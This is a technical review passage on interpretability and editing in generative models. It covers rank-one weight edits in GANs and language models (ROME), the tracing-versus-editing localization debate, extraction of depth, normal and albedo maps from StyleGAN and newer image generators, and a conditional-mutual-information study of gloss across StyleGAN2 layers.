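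$$W_1 KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ removes $V$. Writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, which records how strongly the input channels vary together, leaves

$$(W_1 - W_0)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}$$

The vector $d = C^{-1}k_*$ is the update direction. It depends on the key and on the layer's usual inputs, but not on the new value. Any other key $k$ has its output changed by $\Lambda (d^{\top}k)$, so $d$ determines which keys the edit affects, while $\Lambda$ determines what it adds to their values. The requirement that $k_*$ must return $v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$:

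$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{d^{\top} k_*}$$

Every row of the matrix $\Lambda d^{\top}$ is a multiple of $d$, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

A layer with two input channels and two output numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Its stored keys are (1,1) and (1,0), and $W_0$ is the identity matrix, so each key returns itself. The user wants (1,0) to return (1,2) instead. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

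The key (1,0) currently returns (1,0), which is (0,2) short of the target, and $d^{\top}k_*$ is 1, so $\Lambda$ is (0,2). The new weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1,0) now returns (1,2), and (1,1) still returns (1,1) because the key (1,1) is perpendicular to $d$. An update along the key (1,0) itself would also have made it return (1,2), but it would have changed the value returned for (1,1) to (1,3). Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ avoids this side effect by directing the update away from what the two keys have in common.

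A real layer sees far more keys than it has channels, since every position of every picture supplies one, so some side effects are unavoidable. Suppose the small layer also stores (0,1), which returns itself. The same calculation now gives

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1,0) still gets its new value, but (1,1) returns (1,2) and (0,1) returns (0,0). Both old values are off by 1 in the second number, which gives the smallest possible total squared error.

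The project page for *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* hypothesises that a generator's layers work as optimal memories of this kind, with each rule stored along its own line of possible weight changes. The update formula can be derived without this hypothesis, by defining the stored value of a key as whatever the layer currently outputs for it. $W_0$ then fits perfectly by definition, and the formula gives the edit that achieves the new target while disturbing the layer's outputs as little as possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, derive the version for language models in much the same way, as an edit that meets its target while adding as little variation as possible to the layer's output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training organised the layer as a list of separate rules.

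### From a matrix to a real layer

In a real generator, the matrix multiplication is only one part of a layer. Biases, a nonlinear function, normalisation and, in StyleGAN2, the styles also affect the output $f(k; W)$, so there is no exact formula for $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ from the linear case and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_{\Lambda} \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^{\top}) \rVert$$

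An edit that covers several grid positions involves several keys, so it may need several directions. The weights can then change by any combination of these directions, and the number of directions is the rank of the edit. In most of the experiments, the program adjusts all the layer's weights and, every ten steps, removes any change outside the allowed directions.

In the interface, a user copies a region, such as a hat, from one generated picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The copied features become the target value. The user then marks the heads of a few more horses to show where the rule should apply, and the program computes the update direction from the keys at those locations. Changing a rule takes about eight seconds. The edited StyleGAN2 horse model then puts hats on horses of various shapes, sizes and poses, although neither the training photographs nor the original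 generator's pictures have horses with hats.

### Spires, trees and smiles

For a quantitative test, Bau and colleagues changed the seventh convolution of a StyleGAN2 church model to replace domes with pointed spires or with trees. They generated 10,000 pictures and used a segmentation network to count how many dome pixels had changed to the target category. LPIPS measured how much the rest of the picture changed. The table compares the restricted update with less restricted training, and with a method that aligns pictures and pastes in the edited pixels:

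| Method | Spires: dome pixels changed | Spires: change elsewhere | Trees: dome pixels changed | Trees: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Pasting with alignment and blending | 69.63% | 0.08 | 31.18% | 0.09 |

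Restricting the directions reduced the side effects more than tenfold and made the edit work better. When human raters compared spire pictures from the restricted update with those from full fine-tuning, they judged the fine-tuned version more realistic only 27.1% of the time.

The spire score is somewhat generous, because the segmentation network only has to label the former dome as another part of a building. A plain roof could count as a success. The spire edit also used ten directions, so it isn't evidence that the rule for tower tops lies along a single direction. The tree edit used one direction and changed about half of the dome pixels.

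The advantage was less clear for faces. The unmodified StyleGAN2 produced smiling faces 78.37% of the time. A restricted edit to its ninth convolution raised this to 84.37%, compared with 85.78% for fine-tuning all the weights and 90.94% for changing one layer without restrictions. But the restricted edit changed the rest of the face much less, with an LPIPS of 0.04, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning all the weights and 0.30 for the unrestricted layer change. The restriction therefore seems to help mainly by preserving the rest of the face.

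### Watermarks: one direction against 30 units

Some of the church pictures contain text that resembles stock-photo watermarks, in the middle or along the bottom. Bau and colleagues used this text to compare rewriting with ablating units. They marked the text in ten generated pictures, found the 60 units that correlated most strongly with it, and set the top 30 or all 60 to zero. For rewriting, they used the same ten pictures to compute a single update direction. The target was one picture from which ablating 30 units had removed the watermark.

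| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle, per 1,000 pictures | Watermarks at the bottom, per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rank-one update changed little else in the example pictures. The update even did better than the ablation used to set its target.

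A likely reason is that the watermark units also contribute to other things, and setting a unit to zero removes all of its effects. A rank-one update instead depends on a weighted combination of all the channels, so it can act on the watermark pattern and have little effect when the same units are active for another reason. This fits the clustering and decoding results, in which combinations of channels described a part of the picture better than single channels did.

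The comparison somewhat favours the rank-one update, because Bau and colleagues optimised the update to reach its target but chose the units by correlation and set them to zero without further adjustment. Choosing units by their effect on the picture, as in *GAN Dissection*, and reducing them by the right amounts instead of setting them to zero might also have removed the last few watermarks.

### Reversing the reflections

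Bau and colleagues ran the reflection experiment on the same progressive GAN trained on kitchens. They generated two versions of each of 15 scenes, one with the window units active and one with them inactive. In each pair, a user marked regions far from the windows where the reflected light differed. The program then adjusted one layer's weights so that these regions became dark when there was a window and bright when there was none.

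The earlier edits computed the update direction from a key and $C$. For this edit, the program searched for the direction along with the rest of the change, and every ten steps it used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, to keep only the strongest piece. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the formula $C^{-1}k_*$ would have found the rule for reflections.

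The program repeated the search at every layer, and Bau and colleagues kept layer 6, the second convolution on the 16×16 grid, which had the lowest remaining error. In the example kitchens from the rewritten generator, adding windows weakens the reflections on the table and removing windows strengthens them. The windows and tables remain recognizable.

The paper demonstrates the reversal only with example pictures. It doesn't report how often the reversal works in new kitchens, how much the rest of the picture changes, or how much lower the error was at layer 6 than at layers 5 or 7. The evidence for the reflection edit is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence for the dome and watermark edits, which included counts over thousands of pictures.

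Even a rank-one change to layer 6 could also suit the 15 pairs of scenes used to find it better than new scenes. The search could adjust about 5,000 numbers to fit those pairs, with 512 in the direction $d$ and 4,608 in $\Lambda$, though this is only 0.2% of the layer's 512 × 512 × 9, or about 2.4 million, weights.

The way the pairs were made may also partly explain why layer 6 worked best. If Bau and colleagues activated the window units at layer 4, as in the photo editor, the two versions of a scene are identical until that point. A change to layers 1 to 4 would affect both versions almost identically, so it could hardly reverse the difference between them. Layer 5 would be the first that could easily do so. Earlier layers might already coordinate windows and reflections in an ordinary kitchen, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

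Under the same assumption, the window's signal has passed through only one convolution when it reaches layer 6, so it has spread just 16 pixels. At a tabletop farther away than that, the keys for layer 6 are the same with and without the window, so the edit has the same effect there in both cases. The edit therefore probably changes the signal near the window, before it reaches the table, rather than how the table responds to light.

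### Does a successful edit show where a rule is?

Reversing the link by editing layer 6 doesn't show that layer 6 stores the rule linking windows to reflections. The original horse model had no rule that put hats on horses, and the edit created one. Similarly, an edit at layer 6 could create a new, stronger link from windows to dark tables that overrides an old link located elsewhere, and the pictures would look the same as if the edit had changed the original rule.

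Later work on language models tested this kind of inference more thoroughly, using the same update formula. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original activations at one place in the network at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last part of the subject's name.

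Meng and colleagues then changed facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The key is the average activation for the subject, the value is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, and the update is $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. They edited a plain matrix, so they could calculate $\Lambda$ directly. On a test of 10,000 factual statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They took this as support for the location that tracing had identified, although they also suggested that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

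*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods agree for individual facts. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, outputs correctly, traced each one, and edited it at several layers in turn. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

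The main reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. Scores this high leave little variation for tracing to explain, but they also show that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is located. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing indicates which activations carry a fact, while editing indicates where a change can alter the answer. They list studies that this may affect, including *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, the 2020 study of individual units, and the work on the lamp channel.

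The last two are less prone to this problem. Setting 20 tree units to zero, or turning up one existing channel, gives the experimenter far fewer ways to build a new mechanism than an optimised weight change with thousands of free parameters.

Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. A rank-one update connects something in the layer's input that distinguishes the subject from other subjects to an output that would change the answer, even if the layer normally doesn't use that input or produce that output. They found that many ROME edits in GPT-2 XL closely resemble a change to the activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that normally has no influence on the layer's output, the edits almost completely stopped working.

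Wang and Veitch (2025) give a more extreme example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They examined 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a language model, chosen because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads improved the model's truthfulness far more than editing random heads did, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective as fine-tuning throughout the model.

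### Replies since 2023

Some later work finds more value in knowing where a fact is located. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the result of an edit depends on how researchers locate the fact. Methods that look for the strongest effect on the output tend to find the parts of the model that convert a fact into an answer. After edits to those parts, the model may still reveal the old fact when asked in another form, and further training can restore it. Edits to the parts that first retrieve the fact were more robust. An edit that works on one type of question may be poor evidence of the fact's location, and the evidence is better if the edit works across many types.

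The disagreement between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in language models that fill in masked words over several steps. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where the tracing scores had already fallen.

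Tracing may be too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. Part of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found could therefore come from errors in tracing.

Editing a layer can correct a model's mistake even when it can't show whether the mistake originated there. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) used the same kind of update to make an image classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies rank-one editing to unreliable behaviour in classifiers.

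### What this means for layer 6

The language-model results don't transfer directly to the kitchen generator. In GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward layer is a side branch that adds its output to a main stream, so a fact can bypass it. A progressive GAN has no such bypass, so everything in the picture must pass through every layer. Layer 6 must therefore take part in the link between an added window and its reflection, but so must layers 5 and 7.

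Layer 6 also meets the requirements of Makelov and colleagues' explanation, because its input contains the signal from the window and the later layers can draw tabletops either bright or dark. A search for a rank-one change could connect the two whether or not the original link depends mainly on layer 6. The same is probably true of several neighbouring layers, so it would help to know the error the search reached at each of them. If the error was much lower at layer 6 than at its neighbours, that layer is special in some way. If the errors were similar at layers 5 to 8, the choice of layer was nearly arbitrary.

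A version of causal tracing would test the original link without changing the weights. A researcher could copy the features around the tabletop from the version of a kitchen with a window into the version without one, and repeat this at each layer. The first layer where copying makes the reflection appear is where the window's influence has reached the table. Copying only some of the channels at that layer would then show whether the reflection is encoded in a few units or many.

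## Depth, surface direction, albedo and shading

Where a window's reflection falls on a real table depends on how far away the table is and which way its surface faces. A generator that followed the physics of light would need some record of both. Harry Barrow and Jay Tenenbaum introduced the term "intrinsic image" in 1978 for a map of such a property. An intrinsic image has the same layout as the picture, but each pixel describes the surface visible at that point. A depth map gives the distance from the camera, and StyLitGAN's maps of albedo (surface colour) and shading are intrinsic images too. A normal map gives the direction perpendicular to the surface. This direction has three components between −1 and 1, so it fits into the three colour channels of a picture:

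$$\mathrm{RGB} = \frac{\mathbf{n} + 1}{2}$$

A wall that faces the camera has the normal (0, 0, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1), a light blue.

Researchers already had some evidence that image GANs capture these properties. *GAN2X* (2022) uses GANs to reconstruct the 3D shape, albedo and shininess of several kinds of object without labelled examples. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and colleagues (2023) found a much simpler way to extract maps of these properties from a generator.

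### One offset for every picture

They used a StyleGAN2 that other researchers had trained on bedroom photographs. For each property $c$, they found an offset $d_c$ in W+ that works on every bedroom. When $c$ is depth, for example, $G(w^+ + d_c)$ is approximately the depth map of the picture $G(w^+)$. The generator's weights stay the same.

To find the depth offset, the program generates a bedroom and has an existing depth network estimate its depth map. It then adds the current offset to the same code, generates a second picture and compares it with that map. Gradient descent adjusts only the offset:

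$$d_c = \arg\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{w^+}\Big[L_{\text{Huber}}\big(G(w^+ + d),\; P_c(G(w^+))\big)\Big]$$

$P_c$ is the existing network that supplies the target. The Huber loss is quadratic for small differences but linear for large ones, so a few bad pixels can't dominate it. The existing networks were ZoeDepth for depth, Omnidata-v2 for normals, EVA-02 for objects, and Paradigms for albedo and shading.

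Each search used 2,000 generated bedrooms and took less than two minutes on one graphics processor. About 200 bedrooms were enough to find a usable offset, but the maps of pillows and windows kept improving until about 2,000.

The offset has 7,168 numbers, like a StyLitGAN direction, and they are the same for every room, so it can't store the depth maps of 2,000 different rooms. It could store what the rooms have in common, such as a floor that is nearer at the bottom of the picture. But the shape of a particular bed has to come from the room's code and the generator's weights, which is the main reason to take the result seriously.

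Fixed offsets also produced normal and depth maps in StyleGANs trained on faces and on churches. They failed in StyleGAN-XL, a larger model trained on ImageNet. Even with 10,000 generated pictures, its normal maps only roughly resembled the targets and lacked detail.

### How good the maps are

A generated room has no real depth to measure, so Bhattad and colleagues used the target networks' predictions as the standard. The table gives the average absolute difference from ZoeDepth's depth maps and Omnidata-v2's normal maps. The other networks in the table had learned to predict these properties from labelled examples.

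| Method | Depth error | Normals error |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with a fixed offset | 0.1019 | 0.0834 |
| Omnidata-v2 | 0.1237 | (the standard) |
| Omnidata-v1 | 0.1280 | 0.0501 |
| X-task consistency | 0.1390 | 0.0502 |
| X-task baseline | 0.1388 | 0.0511 |

StyleGAN2 scores better than all four networks on depth, but the search fitted its depth offset to ZoeDepth's output, which the test also used as the reference. Depth networks differ in their conventions, such as how they scale distances, and only the offset could have learned ZoeDepth's. The depth scores are therefore good evidence that the generator can imitate ZoeDepth, but poor evidence that its maps are more accurate than Omnidata's. It would have been fairer to score all the methods against a depth network that the search had not used.

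The offset for normals had the same advantage, but its error was still about two thirds higher than that of the trained networks. Omnidata-v1 also has an advantage in this comparison, because it is an earlier version of the network used as the standard. Bhattad and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are less sharp than those of the best predictors.

Another useful comparison would be with a single average depth map used for every bedroom. Because bedrooms resemble one another, this map might score fairly well, and only the improvement over it would show how much information about each particular room comes from the generator.

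For objects, each offset marks one category, because the generator outputs only three colour channels. The offsets reached a mean IoU of 82.0 over five categories when measured against EVA-02, while DPT, a trained segmentation network, reached 87.7. Beds scored 90.4 (DPT: 93.2) and lamps 71.9 (DPT: 79.3). In some example pictures, the lamp offset marked lamps that EVA-02 had missed. These count as errors in the test, so the lamp score is probably too low. They also suggest that the offset does more than copy its EVA-02 targets.

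Multiplying albedo by shading should reproduce the picture, apart from gloss. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two offsets separately, and in their examples the product of the resulting maps was closer to the picture than the product of the Paradigms maps used as targets. This is encouraging but doesn't show that either map is right, because a method that returned the picture itself as the albedo and plain white as the shading would match perfectly.

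### The same room in different light

Changing a room's lighting doesn't change its shape, so its normal map should stay the same. Bhattad and colleagues tested this with 214 generated scenes, each under 16 kinds of lighting from *StyLitGAN*. They computed the normals under each lighting and compared them with the mean over all 16. The normals from the trained networks differed from the mean by about 8 degrees on average and by up to 14 degrees. StyleGAN2's normals differed considerably less.

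Stability is only useful together with accuracy, because a method that returned the same map for every room would pass this test perfectly. StyleGAN2's normal maps vary from room to room, but they contain less detail that could change.

The test also gives the generator an easier task. A trained network has to infer the shapes from the relit picture alone. StyleGAN2 starts from the room's code and adds the relighting offset, then the offset for normals, so it never has to infer the shape of a bed from pixels darkened by a shadow. The relighting directions also slightly alter some shapes, so a few of the changes in the trained networks' maps may be correct.

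### A control that was too easy

To test whether a suitable offset could make StyleGAN2 turn its pictures into almost anything, Bhattad and colleagues searched for one that swaps the left and right halves of every picture. The search failed, and they concluded that StyleGAN is not a general image-processing machine.

The architecture makes this failure likely whether or not the generator represents depth. Styles act equally at every position, so they cannot directly move something across the picture. Swapping the halves of a 256-pixel picture would move everything in it by 128 pixels, which has nothing to do with how bedrooms look. Turning the picture into a map of depth, normals or albedo changes only the colours and leaves everything in place.

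The control therefore rules out only image processing that rearranges the picture. A harder control would keep every object in place and recolour it by a rule without physical meaning, such as making beds and curtains white and everything else black. An offset might manage this too, since it succeeded with single categories. If it did, the depth result would still show that the generator has detailed information about each point of the room, but depth would no longer seem special.

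### Accessible, but at which layer?

The offset changes all 14 codes, so it shifts style channels at every layer, by the same amounts in every picture. Some of these style channels belong to the colour-output layers, which compute each colour as a weighted sum of the channels in the feature map. Changing these weights is much like training the kind of linear decoder that Xu and Zheng used for object labels, except that here each channel has only one adjustable number, shared by all three colours.

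An ordinary bedroom's feature maps may already contain its depth in a simple form, in which case the offset only makes the colour-output layers display it. The offset may instead change the earlier convolutions so that they compute a depth map they would not compute for an ordinary picture. The published result fits both explanations. Applying the offset to the colour-output channels alone would help to distinguish them. This test has to be done in StyleSpace, because in W+ most of the colour-output layers share their codes with convolutions.

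For the same reason, the offset can't show which layers represent depth or albedo. That requires measuring each layer separately, as in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*.

### Small added weights

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, looked for a method that also works on generators without a W+ space. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weights frozen and adds a small trainable matrix to some of them. In StyleGAN, they added it to the affine maps that compute the style channels:

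$$s_\ell = (A_\ell + B_\ell C_\ell)\,w + b_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the matrix and bias of layer $\ell$'s original affine map. $B_\ell$ has 8 columns and $C_\ell$ has 8 rows, so together they add 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144 for a full 512-by-512 matrix. The added change $B_\ell C_\ell w$ depends on the picture's code $w$, whereas a fixed offset changes the styles by the same amount in every picture.

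With this flexibility, the LoRA version halved the fixed offset's score on one of two error measures for normals (from 46.65 to 23.55) and lowered the other by a third (from 16.64 to 10.92) on the same 500 generated pictures. The fixed offset's 16.64 is almost exactly 200 times the 0.0834 in the original study, so Du and colleagues probably measured the same error on normals that run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and multiplied it by 100. If so, the LoRA version's error would be about 0.055 on the original scale, close to the trained networks' 0.050.

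They also tried VQGAN, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. As before, existing networks supplied both the targets and the standard for scoring:

| Generator | Training pictures | Added weights | Average error of normals | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 0.18% | 20.0° | 62.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 0.57% | 16.9° | 90.7% |
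| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 0.29% | 15.3° | 93.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 0.57% | 13.9° | 66.9% |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 0.29% | 24.1° | 38.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | Varied | 0.17% | 16.6° | 52.6% |

The last column gives the share of pixels whose depth differs from the standard by less than a factor of 1.25. These shares can't be compared between kinds of picture. Du and colleagues rated StyleGAN2's depth maps as good for bedrooms and only moderate for faces, although the faces score higher. All of a face is at nearly the same distance from the camera, so even a crude depth map stays within the limit.

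StyleGAN-XL failed on ImageNet again. Du and colleagues link this to its poor image quality and report that generators with a better FID tend to give better maps. The evidence comes from three face generators and three versions of Stable Diffusion, which is enough to suggest a trend but not to establish its cause.

An adapter adds weights, so it may itself have learned to estimate normals, a problem that a fixed offset mostly avoids. Du and colleagues checked this by training the same adapter on Stable Diffusion's network with random weights, and the results were bad. The adapter therefore relies on what the network learned in its original training. Because this control used Stable Diffusion, it is only indirect evidence about StyleGAN.

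Stable Diffusion can also take a photograph as input, so its estimates can be tested against measured geometry. The adapted model was trained on 4,000 photographs from the DIODE collection, with targets from the existing networks. Its average error on normals was 20.3 degrees, compared with 18.9 for Omnidata-v2, the network that supplied the targets for normals. But its median error was slightly lower than Omnidata-v2's (12.5 degrees against 13.4), so copying can't explain all of its accuracy.

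DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled photographs but not to generate pictures, did about as well with the same kind of adapter (19.7 degrees on average). Many networks therefore seem to learn depth and surface direction from photographs, whether or not they are trained to generate pictures.

Du and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed throughout the network. In Stable Diffusion, adapters on all the attention layers worked best, adapters on only the first or last part of the network worked less well, and training never converged with adapters on only the middle part. As with editing facts in language models, these results show where a change is effective, which is not necessarily where the information is.

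### The image generators of 2026

Recent image generators can produce these maps for real photographs, and some beat specialist networks. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, mixing a small share of depth, normal and object-mask examples into its usual data. Across four test collections, the resulting model, Vision Banana, had an average error of 18.9 degrees on normals, compared with 19.6 for the best specialist. It estimated 92.9% of depths to within a factor of 1.25, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. Gabeur and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator already had the necessary representations. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the extra training taught it, because the model and data are proprietary.

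In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) built an open version of the method by retraining all the transformer weights of the image generator FLUX.2 Klein on at least 2.1 million pairs of pictures and targets. The retrained model's surface normals had an error of 19.9 degrees on NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth. A second version had an error of 13.2 to 13.5 degrees, but its training included parts of some of the test collections. Both versions are useful predictors, but retraining on this scale reveals much less about the original generator than an offset of 7,168 numbers does.

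Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, came closer to the StyleGAN experiment. They changed no weights and simply asked three public image-editing models to turn a photograph into a depth map or a normal map. On NYUv2, the best of the three for each property did well:

| Model | Average error of normals | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
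| FireRed-Image-Edit | 17.7° | 59.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 20.5° | 75.6% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 67.9° | 82.2% |

FireRed's normals were as good as Vision Banana's on the same photographs (17.8 degrees), but its depth maps were the worst of the three. LongCat was best on depth but did badly on normals, often producing a stylised picture instead of a normal map. Liu and colleagues point out that these scores therefore also depend on whether a model can use the colour code and follow the instruction. They helped the models a little by rescaling each depth map to fit the measurements and by choosing whichever of 48 axis conventions suited each model best.

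The old bedroom result is cleaner than all of these in one respect, because StyleGAN2's training set contained only photographs of bedrooms. Depth maps and normal maps are common on the web, so the training data of a model trained on enormous numbers of pictures probably included many of them, and the model may have learned the task directly.

### Having a map and using it

Adding the depth offset makes the generator output a depth map instead of a picture, so this is a decoding experiment that uses the generator's own layers as the decoder. It doesn't test whether the generator uses depth to draw the room, because it doesn't make the room deeper or move the bed. An intervention would test this by changing whatever carries the bed's depth and checking whether the bed looks smaller and farther away in the finished picture.

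*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) reports a test of this kind for viewing direction in eight newer models. In all eight, a simple decoder could use the activations to identify the camera's viewing direction for two objects, even for directions absent from its training data. But changing this part of the activations in PixArt-α, a diffusion model, changed the objects and not the viewpoint.

In the talk *What Do Generative Image Models Know?*, Bhattad says that image generators encode depth, normals and albedo but still make mistakes in perspective and draw inconsistent shadows. A depth map taken from such a generator can match its picture well even when the picture shows a room that couldn't exist.

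## Gloss and illumination in a generator trained on images with known properties

Most of the scores for objects, lighting and depth depend on a second network that estimates the property from the picture, and its mistakes affect the scores. Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) avoided this problem in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*. They made their own painterly images, so they knew the shape, lighting, gloss, colour and painting style of every object, and trained a StyleGAN2 on the images without these labels. They then used the labels to measure which layers' codes carry each property.

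Their main interest was gloss, which is hard to separate from other properties of a scene, such as lighting. A gold ring looks shinier under a jeweller's spotlights than in dull light, although the metal is the same. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia, 2025) had already separated aspects of material appearance with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. StyleGAN2 can take a separate code at every layer, so researchers can also use it to find the stage of image generation at which a property appears.

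### Making the images

The set shows 20 shapes in three styles (charcoal, ink pen and oil painting), under four illuminations, with seven levels of gloss and six colours:

$$20 \times 3 \times 4 \times 7 \times 6 = 10{,}080$$

Every combination of properties occurs exactly once, so an object's shape or colour does not help predict its gloss. Properties are rarely this independent in photographs of faces, where grey hair and wrinkles, for example, tend to occur together.

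In *Artist-Inator*, Subias, Daniel-Soriano and colleagues (2025) asked artists to paint spheres at four levels of gloss. The researchers rendered other objects at seven levels of surface roughness, from 0 (the glossiest) to 0.7, and used a program called StyLit to paint each object in the style of one of the spheres. The objects with roughness 0.12, 0.24 and 0.35 shared one painted sphere, and those at 0.47 and 0.58 shared another, so the brushstrokes changed along with the gloss. When Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tried these images in a preliminary experiment, their model began to group them by brushstroke instead of gloss.

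They solved this by isolating the strokes. For each style, they divided the least glossy painted sphere, pixel by pixel, by a photorealistic rendering of the same sphere, which left mostly the pattern of strokes. They applied this pattern to rendered spheres at all seven gloss levels and gave the results to StyLit as guides, so the highlight changes while the strokes stay the same.

Gloss is easier to separate from style in these images than it would be in real paintings, because the highlight in every style is a photorealistic one covered with strokes. An artist might instead show shine with cross-hatching or a plain white ellipse. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that including such conventions would require a different way of making the images, and probably some labels during training.

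### A different code for each layer

The generator has 16 layers in W+, numbered from 0. To find codes for the painted images, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues froze the generator and trained an encoder, pSp, which takes an image and outputs one code per layer. The encoder is trained to output codes from which the generator can reproduce the image.

The measurement depends on the encoder, which gives each layer its own code. If all the layers shared a single code $w$, the map of information by layer would be flat instead of having peaks.

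The map still partly reflects the generator, because the encoder can reproduce a shiny teapot only by putting the information about its shine into a layer whose code affects shine. But if the codes of three layers all affect shine, the encoder's training determines which of them it uses, and another encoder might use different ones.

The reconstructions were close to the originals, with an average pixel error of 0.027 and an average structural similarity of 0.801, where 1 is a perfect match. These averages somewhat overstate how well gloss was reproduced, because the plain white background is easy to reproduce and a highlight covers few pixels. The example reconstructions do change from matte to glossy as the originals do.

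### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the code at one layer, $Y$ the property of interest, such as gloss, and $Z$ the other four properties. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) - H(Y|X,Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about gloss when the object's shape, style, colour and illumination are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's code is known too.

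With seven equally common gloss levels that are independent of the other properties, the first term is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits. If the code narrowed the gloss to two equally likely levels, 1 bit of uncertainty would remain, so the code would carry about 1.81 bits of information.

An estimate from real data tends to be too high. Each code has 512 numbers, but only seven images share the same shape, style, colour and illumination. With so many numbers and so few images, some pattern in the codes will seem to distinguish the gloss levels by chance. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels at random, repeated the calculation and subtracted the average result:

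$$\mathrm{Corr\_MI}(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{perm}}\big[I(X;Y_{\text{perm}}|Z)\big]$$

Shuffling the labels destroys any real link between them and the codes, so any information still measured must be spurious. If a layer scored 2.0 bits with the true labels and 0.5 bits with shuffled ones, its corrected score would be 1.5 bits.

Scores for the same property can be compared across layers, but comparing scores between properties is less straightforward. The maximum is 1.58 bits for the three styles and 4.32 bits for the 20 shapes, so a higher peak for shape does not necessarily mean that the codes represent shape better.

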